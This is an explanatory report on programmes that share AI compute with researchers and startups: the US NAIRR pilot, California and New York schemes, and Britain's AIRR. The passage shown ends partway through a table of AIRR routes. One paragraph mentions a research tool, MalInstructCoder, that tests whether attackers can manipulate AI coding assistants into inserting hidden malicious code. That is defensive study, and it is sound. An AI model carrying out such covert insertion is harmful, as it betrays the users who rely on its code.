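# Sharing AI compute with startups, researchers and universities: the programmes and what they mean for safety

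## What compute is, who has it and how it can be shared

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study artificial intelligence (AI) models. A handful of companies own most of the world's supply. Governments in the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and China run programmes that give some compute to universities, startups and independent researchers, or sell it to them below the market price. Several AI and cloud companies also run their own credit schemes. Compute that a government owns, rents or subsidises for outside users is usually called public compute.

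Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple multiplications at once. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. To add up different kinds of hardware, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. This is still the usual unit, although faster chips have since come out.

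A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for multiplying them with whatever the user types in. Training sets the weights. The computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model to work out an answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs running for weeks, with fast links between them because each step depends on all of them. Answering one person's question takes a few GPUs a few seconds, but answering a billion people's questions takes a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference.

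How researchers can use GPUs to study a model depends on whether its weights are public. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and sells answers through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send in text and get text back. Most frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, keep their best models closed, so even ten thousand GPUs would not let a university examine their internal workings.

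### Five ways to share it

The oldest way to share compute is to give researchers time on a public supercomputer. A government or university owns the machine, a committee awards each project an allocation (a fixed amount of compute for a set time), and the researchers submit their jobs to a queue. They can run almost any code, train a model from scratch, or study the internals of an open-weight model, but they can't choose the hardware and they have to wait their turn. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about their own institutions' clusters, which work the same way, and one respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU.

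A government can instead subsidise commercial GPU-hours, paying part of what a private data centre charges. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Users have much the same technical freedom as on a public machine, and the government doesn't have to build anything. But users still pay the rest, so the subsidy helps a funded startup more than a student with no budget.

Cloud credits are a prepaid balance with one cloud company, which the holder can spend on GPUs, storage or anything else the company sells. The amount of compute they buy depends on that company's prices, and the holder can't use them with a cheaper supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that dependence on a few providers may steer university research towards topics that suit the providers' platforms. This seems plausible, but the article is a narrative review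 and doesn't measure the effect.

API credits are prepaid use of a company's model, not of a computer. The researcher sends prompts and reads replies. This is enough to test how the most capable closed models behave, which no amount of GPU time allows. It isn't enough to see the weights or the calculations between prompt and reply, to train a new model, or to repeat an experiment after the company retires the model. Researchers who win AI access may also still need their university's permission to use it. *After the Award* (2026) is about this "authorization gap".

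The last arrangement, hosted access to a model's internals, exists because large models don't fit on small machines. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 GPU commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can't load the model at that precision, even though the weights are free to download. A host with enough GPUs can load the model once and let many outsiders read, and sometimes change, the intermediate numbers it computes. This suits people who study how models compute their answers, but it doesn't normally let them train a model, and access to a closed model requires the owner's consent.

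In all five arrangements, users reach the chips through a provider, so the provider can run a know-your-customer check, asking who the user is and what the compute is for. Nobody can run this check on a person who uses downloaded weights on a private machine.

### What a GPU-hour buys

Programmes announce their size in GPUs, GPU-hours, money or FLOP, and one conversion makes most of these comparable. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak: Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put 200,000 H100-equivalents at 1.98 × 10²⁰. No real job runs at peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a training run gets 40% of it. Then one GPU-hour gives

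10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| H100 GPU-hours | Training compute | The same thing as hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7 × 10²² FLOP | 100 GPUs for three weeks |
| 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 GPUs for six weeks |
| 7 million | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 GPUs for nearly ten months |

The bottom row matters in law because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The Act puts extra duties on the developers of such models.

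Assuming 40% of peak performance is reasonable for a skilled team. On Marlowe, Stanford University's shared GPU cluster, a 24-hour test run across 192 H100s reached 45%, according to *Events & Updates* from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Beginners can expect much less. When Khandelwal and colleagues timed training code with default settings, it took about six times as long as an estimate that assumed full use of the chips, which implies that it ran at roughly a sixth of peak.

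In the same tests, a tuned setup could train Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion weights, in 32 days on eight H100s. That is about 6,100 GPU-hours, so an award of 50,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train it eight times. Marlowe delivered 3 million GPU-hours in its first 22 months, and more than 200 research groups have now used it. If Stanford had spent all of those hours on training a single model, the run would have used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold.

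The conversion can mislead in two ways. First, an hour on the older A100, still the most common chip in academic papers, provides about a third as much compute as an hour on an H100. Second, the total doesn't show how many chips a user can have at once. A million GPU-hours on ten GPUs would take eleven years, and a very large model wouldn't fit in their memory.

### Who has it

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus had 200,000 chips and more than fifty times Summit's performance. Pilz and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, gathered data on about 500 such systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and automated web searches. They included a machine if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the leading machine's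 performance. Companies owned less than 40% of these systems' total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and it probably understates the corporate share because governments publicise their machines while companies often keep quiet about theirs. The costs are also consistent with a larger corporate share. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware, and the most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each.

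Ownership is also concentrated among a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little hardware and rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by the five leading developers in December 2025 run from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) to 1.74 million for OpenAI. Each estimate has a wide range, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. A fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents could supply the seven million GPU-hours needed to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in about four hours, if one job could use all of it.

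The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the leading developers were using a little over a third. Epoch AI points out that a lot of AI compute is in other hands, although that may not last, since the top developers' compute has been growing faster than the total. There is more room for sharing than the ownership figures suggest, because many of the chips are for rent.

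Universities have far fewer chips than this, and the number varies widely between them. Marlowe has 248 H100s. Harvard's Kempner Institute had 528 data-centre GPUs before an expansion that adds 616 more. The University of Texas at Austin passed 5,000 in 2025 and set aside more than 1,000 for its generative AI centre, according to UT Austin (2025). Its total is exceptional for a university, but the smallest of the five developers has about 120 H100-equivalents for each of those chips. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop with four gaming-class GPUs.

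That survey is the usual source for what academics have, but it is now out of date. It ran for three weeks in April 2024, spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and drew 50 respondents from 35 institutions, mostly PhD students. The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds rated their cluster at three out of five or lower, 41% could not run a job across more than one server, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Fifty volunteers are weak evidence about academia as a whole, but larger studies have found similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that other work builds on) and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46, so a few projects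 used far more than the rest.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 natural language processing papers at three leading conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the capacity of four A100s or one and a quarter H100s. That is about a fourteenfold improvement in academic hardware in five years. Over the same period, at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured, the leading supercomputers would have improved about a hundredfold. This widening gap between frontier developers and everyone else is called the compute divide.

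Both studies of papers depend on what authors choose to report, and authors often report nothing. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined stated a number of GPUs. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper listed, often for experiments left out of the paper. Published figures therefore probably understate how much compute research takes.

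The divide is clearest in who makes the models. Stanford HAI counts 95 "notable" models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from industry and academia together, and one from academia alone. The list comes from Epoch AI, which selects models partly for advancing the state of the art, and this favours whoever can afford the largest training runs. The list doesn't measure who does AI research. In the papers Hao and colleagues collected, academic senior authors outnumbered industry ones by 4,851 to 1,425.

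### How much of it research needs

Researchers can rent compute they don't own, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which makes the divide less serious than the ownership figures suggest, but only for small jobs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, an ordinary research grant could cover 50,000 hours, at $100,000, but not seven million, at $14 million. Pilz and colleagues judge that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, is too expensive for most academics. Few academics rent at all, and *$100K or 100 Days* has a price comparison that explains why. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) also finds commercial clouds prohibitively expensive, though technically adequate for leading research.

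A better objection is that much good work needs little compute. Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of the model above, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s could reproduce it in 18 days with the same training recipe, using well under half the GPU time. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90% of the total reported, but only 27 to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, and hardware explained almost none of the variation between papers. Hao and colleagues also found only a modest link between GPU counts and citations, but a stronger one when they measured processing power.

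Researchers have ranked compute below other needs. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. 90% said specialised talent was very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics were not significantly more worried about future access than people in industry. The heaviest users of compute, however, were more worried than others and wanted more compute.

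This evidence is a reason to doubt that a GPU grant alone will transform a department. But the survey took place in the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, when a typical AI project looked quite different. All of these studies also have a selection problem. A researcher with four GPUs learns to ask questions that four GPUs can answer, and may then honestly report that compute is no great obstacle. Citation counts cover only the papers that people managed to write, so they miss experiments that nobody outside a company could afford. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the harm such gaps have done. After CLIP, an influential image model, came out in 2021, it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the field had given too much credit to CLIP's training method.

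How much compute researchers need depends on the question they are studying. A few GPUs are enough to fine-tune a small model (train it further on new data) or to study how it works. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands, and testing a closed model takes API credits or the company's cooperation, whatever hardware the researcher has. Even well-targeted sharing programmes can fail to reach some researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023, although those systems were also open to applicants from smaller institutions.

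Any programme that shares compute therefore raises three questions. The first is whether it reduces the concentration of capability, meaning a few organisations' control of the most capable AI and the means to build it. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours won't produce a rival to a frontier model, but it might keep a university group going that can check frontier developers' claims. The second is whether the programme produces safety research, meaning work on finding, explaining and preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems, or whether the compute goes to other things. The third is whether it creates new risks by helping more people to train or alter capable models than anyone can monitor.

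## The United States: the National AI Research Resource and the state programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's main programme for sharing AI compute with researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, runs it with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that the government already pays for, along with cloud credits, model access and software that companies donate. It has no supercomputer of its own. Some states have their own projects. New York has built machines for its universities, and California's main AI safety law includes a plan for a public cloud.

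### From a task force to an Operations Center

Congress started the process with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study whether a shared national resource was feasible. The task force had twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had long campaigned for a national research cloud, and the head of AI at Google Cloud. According to NSF, the group started work in June 2021, held eleven public meetings and dissolved in April 2023, 90 days after submitting its final report. The report proposed a phased plan with an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

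No money on that scale followed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a pilot instead, and NSF launched one in January 2024 using existing machines and whatever its partners offered. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. It continued under President Trump, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed NAIRR. That September, NSF invited bids to run a permanent Operations Center.

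NSF announced the winner on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin as its partner. Both centers' universities had a member on the original task force. The San Diego center's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), lists the new center's tasks as building a single national web portal, coordinating everyone who supplies resources, training and supporting users, and gradually taking over functions from the pilot.

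The center will have about $7 million a year. The call for bids, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offers a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years, and Bruch gives the same total for the award that NSF made. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, which would come to $175 million. The call doesn't allow the center to spend the money on GPUs for researchers, research projects or competitions to select new machines. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

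### Where the compute comes from

The core of NAIRR is a set of university supercomputers that NSF funds. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) listed them in January 2026. Together they had 1,360 H100s or closely related GPUs: 608 on Vista in Texas, 456 on DeltaAI in Illinois, 136 on Expanse in San Diego, and 80 each on machines in Pittsburgh and at Purdue University. About 2,100 older or smaller GPUs brought the total to roughly 3,500.

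If all 1,360 of the best chips ran for a year at the 40% efficiency assumed in the previous section, they would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train one model above the EU's "systemic risk" threshold. In practice they could never do this, because they are at five sites and hundreds of projects share them. NAIRR also shares some of these machines with ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating supercomputer time. Even the smallest of the five leading AI developers has about 450 times as many H100-equivalents.

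Adding to this stock is expensive. NSF paid $5.3 million to expand Expanse with 34 servers of four H100s each, or about $39,000 per GPU (Bruch, 2024, *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*).

Other agencies mostly contribute data and expertise. For example, NASA and the weather and ocean agency NOAA offer datasets, and the standards agency NIST advises on testing and risk management. The Department of Energy also offered computing time on experimental AI chips and on the Summit supercomputer, which has since shut down.

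Twenty-eight companies, nonprofits and foundations made commitments during the pilot. NSF's list includes these:

| Donor | What it pledged |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to leading models |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards training a model for scientific research |
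| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million of online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |

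The dollar figures are hard to compare with a government budget because each company prices its own gift. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours would be worth $2 million at the $2 per hour assumed earlier. Donors also decide what their gifts are for, which is why Anthropic's original offer went to climate research and OpenAI's to safety.

Donations can also stop. Dahan's list marks Nvidia's cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", and they had the same label in training slides from the previous September. The pledges may have run out. A researcher who applied in January 2026 couldn't get the biggest cloud contribution on NSF's list. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that without continuing funds, a public resource may also end up with hardware that is plentiful but obsolete.

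### How a proposal becomes an allocation

Applicants must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States. Universities and nonprofits of any size qualify, and companies sometimes do. A few machines are open only to US citizens. The project needs an AI component, and its results must be open. The openness rule makes NAIRR a poor fit for most startups, although NSF says the next phase will create "practical pathways" for them.

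A full request works like this:

1. The lead researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, which says what the team wants to do and shows how it calculated the compute it needs.
2. At least two reviewers read it, in a cycle that runs about once a month. They judge how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR, how experienced the team is, and whether the resource estimate makes sense.
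3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches the successful proposals to machines or credits. It can cut the amount or switch the resource.
4. The applicant hears within three months, then spends one to three weeks getting set up. The team has twelve months to use the allocation.

Companies sit on the matching committee, so an applicant who wants only government machines can ask to keep the proposal hidden from those companies. This option would matter to someone planning to study a donor's products. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers who depend on government compute also need safeguards for their independence from the government.

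The identity checks are fairly simple. Applicants need an institutional email address and must name every team member. NAIRR publishes each project's abstract and its leader's name. None of the six criteria is about misuse.

NAIRR has no standard size for a full allocation. The best guide is the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop (2025) used to train applicants in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. One request, which they rate as excellent, is for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip. The team planned about 200 training runs and knew from earlier work that one run took about 500 hours on an A100. If all the GPU time were on A100s, it would total around 2 × 10²² FLOP, about one four-hundredth of the EU threshold. Another request is for no GPU time, only $16,000 of OpenAI credits to answer questions from users of a public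 data service for a year.

A weaker sample application requests 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, but the experiments it cites add up to less than 6,000. Michael and Middelkoop object that a reviewer can't work out one number from the other, and they advise applicants to "show your math". NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions an actual award of 5,000 hours on a Texas machine to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

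This process favours people who already have some compute. Applicants have to show experience at a similar scale and give timings from earlier runs, which is difficult for someone whose college owns one desktop. NSF has partly fixed this with Start-Up allocations. Applicants fill in a short form, get an answer within two weeks, and can receive up to three months on one machine to run tests and gather timings. There is also a classroom track, with a sample request for 3,000 GPU-hours for 150 students to do a final project, or 20 hours each.

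In 2025 NAIRR added a track called Deep Partnerships, in which a company or nonprofit works closely with a research team. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software and is a NAIRR partner, had found the ordinary route frustrating. Its *Two Years In* describes proposals "being rejected without clear recourse", review delays, and little chance to talk to applicants before a decision. It also reports significant improvements in the second year. OpenMined has an interest in the programme, so its criticism is probably more informative than its praise.

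### Who has used it

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Allen and Taufer, in a piece for the Computing Community Consortium, an association of computing researchers, put the number at about 900 "research teams and educators" over the first two and a half years. The two figures probably don't conflict, since the larger one includes people who used NAIRR for teaching. The number of teams grew steadily, from over 400 after 18 months to over 600 after two years.

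Demand has been much larger than supply. Researchers asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in roughly the first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*, which takes the number from a report at NAIRR's annual meeting. All 3,500 GPUs on Dahan's list, running continuously, would deliver about 30 million hours a year. The 100 million figure counts hours requested, not delivered, so it doesn't show that "the compute is available", as OpenMined suggests at one point. It is also an imprecise measure of need, because applicants have a reason to ask for too much when they expect a committee to cut the request, and the 72,000-hour sample suggests that some of them miscalculate.

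NSF describes NAIRR as a way to reach people the existing system leaves out. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive ("R1") universities made up about 71% of users of the older national systems from 2014 to 2023. NAIRR's early numbers are almost the same, with 69% of requests coming from R1 universities, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from nonprofits. The NAIRR figures count requests rather than users, and they predate the Start-Up track, which may have changed the mix. But they suggest that opening a programme to everyone does little by itself to change who applies.

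An allocation also doesn't pay for anyone's time. Researchers surveyed by Gelles and colleagues said they needed skilled people more than compute. In 2025 NSF made about 20% fewer new grants than the year before, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A NAIRR award does little for a group that has just lost the grant that paid its students.

### How much of the pilot went to safety

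The NAIRR Pilot's opening call, in 2024, made "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" its first priority, ahead of healthcare, the environment and education. It covered work on testing AI systems, making models more accurate and less biased, interpreting what they learn, defending them against attacks, and ensuring that they meet "safety guarantees". This is broader than safety research as defined here, since a project to make a medical model more accurate could qualify.

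The first 35 projects received their allocations in May 2024. Twenty-seven of them ran on NSF-funded machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The topics included deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis, according to Singer (2024), *NSF-led National AI Research Resource Pilot awards first round access*.

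The priority lasted only a few months. That same May, the University of Rhode Island's staff notice *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) described a new call with five subject areas: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy"; cancer treatment; farming and power grids; manufacturing; and climate. By September 2025 NAIRR had six focus areas, and none of them used the word "safety". The closest covered both AI for scientific discovery and methods that "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability and security are both central to safety research, so the change in wording matters less than safety's loss of priority.

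NSF's progress figures count projects, students and states but don't divide the compute by topic, so they don't show what share went to safety. If all 35 first-round projects counted as safety work, they would make up about 4% of the projects to date, and some later projects belong in the safety total too. Someone could produce a proper estimate by reading the 800 published abstracts.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five projects, two of which are clearly relevant to safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. They concluded that attacks on the assistants themselves are a new security risk. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses the DeltaAI machine to let outside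 researchers examine the internal computations of large models. A single allocation to a project like this can serve many research groups, so counting projects understates its value.

The remaining three projects identify farm pests, plan cervical cancer treatment, and test whether AI can untie knots. NSF picked these five to show the programme's range, so the two-in-five share of safety projects may not hold for the programme as a whole. Elsewhere, doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to check whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, stay reliable and trustworthy.

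A university can do all of this work with tens of thousands of GPU-hours, mostly on open models. The work is useful, and much of it would have been hard without NAIRR. But OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million was the only pledge on NSF's list specifically for safety research on a leading developer's models.

### NAIRR Secure

Some of the most useful research data cannot legally be uploaded to an ordinary shared machine. American hospitals, for example, must protect patient records under a privacy law called HIPAA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead a separate track, NAIRR Secure, for research that uses such data.

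Researchers log in to a protected environment where the data is held, run their analysis there, and take out only results that don't identify anyone. NIH contributes computing platforms and biomedical datasets. The data company Palantir supports its software at NIH for a national collection of clinical records, and another company, Datavant, pledged $2.6 million of tools and staff time for linking records about the same patient without revealing the patient's identity. The wider pilot also includes a secure enclave for statistical analysis of federal data.

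A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used NAIRR Secure to develop models that write cancer reports. The team worked on generating synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) so that the models could learn without exposing patients' information. A related project at Indiana University, through Deep Partnerships, is building a small language model to remove names and other identifying details from medical text. The model runs inside a "trusted execution environment", a part of the processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator.

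"Secure" here refers to data privacy. The track isn't a place to test models for dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't screen research that might produce them.

### What Congress has done

NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. Members of both parties first introduced a bill to create one, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. The Senate's commerce committee approved it, but it never became law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the House version in the next Congress, in March 2025. Four senators reintroduced the Senate version in April 2026. Their bill would also focus on making AI safer and more reliable, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

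The House bill has gone further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Obernolte argued that as training takes more and more compute, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". He wants it to continue in universities as well. That is a more modest aim than building public rivals to the companies' models, and NAIRR could plausibly achieve it. In early September, MeriTalk still described the programme as lacking permanent status.

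The committee's unanimous vote is less impressive because the bill would cost so little. The House version would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry, with no new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*. The bill would make the programme permanent but leave its supply of compute as uncertain as before. Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine NAIRR with safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. That draft could give NAIRR a second route into law, but it would also tie a popular programme to a much more contentious debate.

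For now, Congress funds NAIRR through the annual budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, the House appropriations committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $30 million. Congress settled on the Senate figure, according to both the University of Colorado and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NSF as a whole received $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4%, so NAIRR gets about one dollar in every 290 of the agency's budget.

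The task force's plan would have cost over $400 million a year on average, about fourteen times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because NSF pays for many of the supercomputers from other parts of its budget. Still, at Expanse's price of $39,000 per GPU, $30 million would buy fewer than 800 H100s, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

### California, New York and the regional hubs

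California's plan, CalCompute, is part of SB 53, a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law is better known for its safety rules, which require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had included CalCompute in an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

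SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium, with seats for universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and AI experts, to design a public cloud that would support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. The state would own the cloud, preferably through the University of California, and employ people to help researchers use it. By 1 January 2027, the consortium must report on what the cloud would cost, how it should be governed and who should get access. However, these provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money for them, and SB 53 provides none. If the cloud is set up at the University of California, the university may accept private donations for it.

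It makes sense to put public compute and safety rules in one law because the rules make companies publish claims about their models, and outsiders need compute and expertise to check those claims. But SB 53 connects the two only loosely. The safety duties bind companies whether or not CalCompute exists, and the law doesn't reserve any of the planned compute for safety research.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024 as a consortium of the state's public and private universities, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the two public university systems, together with the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. The initial plan was for more than $400 million in funding, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from the members and private donors. The consortium put its computers at the University at Buffalo. Its first system, Alpha, was running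 before the end of 2024, and a larger one, Beta, followed.

Empire AI probably moved faster because it had money and a defined group of users from the beginning. The member universities were paying for machines that their own researchers would use, so they had a strong incentive to get them running. But access depends on membership, so a researcher at a small college outside the consortium doesn't benefit, whereas that researcher could at least apply to NAIRR.

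NSF now wants other states to try something similar. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, more than three times NAIRR's appropriation for the year. In each hub, state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to expand access to compute and train people to use it. The NAIRR Operations Center will coordinate with the hubs. The idea came partly from talks between NSF, industry and philanthropy about how states could pool resources, and OpenMined names Empire AI as a leading example.

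The places that most need a hub may find it hardest to organise one. New York has wealthy universities and donors who could put in more than $100 million. Allen and Taufer found that in states NSF classes as historically short of research funding, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. They warn that such universities often lack the staff and infrastructure to lead a large project, and join projects led by others instead.

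## Britain: the AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's programme for sharing AI compute with researchers, companies and public bodies. The government bought new machines for it, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, whereas NAIRR mostly shares machines that NSF was already paying for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the programme at first, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has since taken over. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, handles most applications. Since March 2026, a government investment fund called Sovereign AI has also given startups time on the machines.

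### The machines and the pledge to grow them

Isambard-AI is by far the larger of the two original machines. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", according to the government's guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each superchip combines an ordinary processor with one GPU of the H100's generation, so Isambard-AI has about four times as many of these GPUs as all five of the main NAIRR machines together. Isambard-AI's GPUs are also all in one place, with fast links between them. Many projects share the machine, but at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a single job using all of it would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about eight weeks.

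Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In 2026 Cambridge upgraded it with newer AMD chips and renamed it Zenith. The upgrade cost £36 million and, according to the companies involved, made the machine six times as powerful (National Technology News, *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*). In January 2026, DSIT had announced a sixfold increase in "supercomputing capacity" (*Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*), but this applies only to the Cambridge machine. Even if each of Dawn's chips counted as a full H100, the upgrade would take AIRR's total from about 6,500 H100-equivalents to about 11,600, less than double.

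In January 2025 the government pledged to make AIRR at least twenty times larger by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion. The first stage cost £250 million, so each pound will have to buy nearly five times as much compute as before. The price of the Zenith upgrade suggests that this is possible, although that upgrade used a building and staff Cambridge already had. The plans also include a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, whose funding the current and previous governments have argued over at length.

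Twenty times the original two machines would be about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That would transform British academic computing, but the smallest of the five leading AI developers was already using 615,000 in December 2025. British machines are also falling in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026 and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The ranking leaves out many of the largest company machines because their owners don't enter them.

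### How to get an allocation

AIRR has had several routes, for projects of very different sizes:

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 over three months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 over three months |
| Innovator | Larger teams, including companies | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months |
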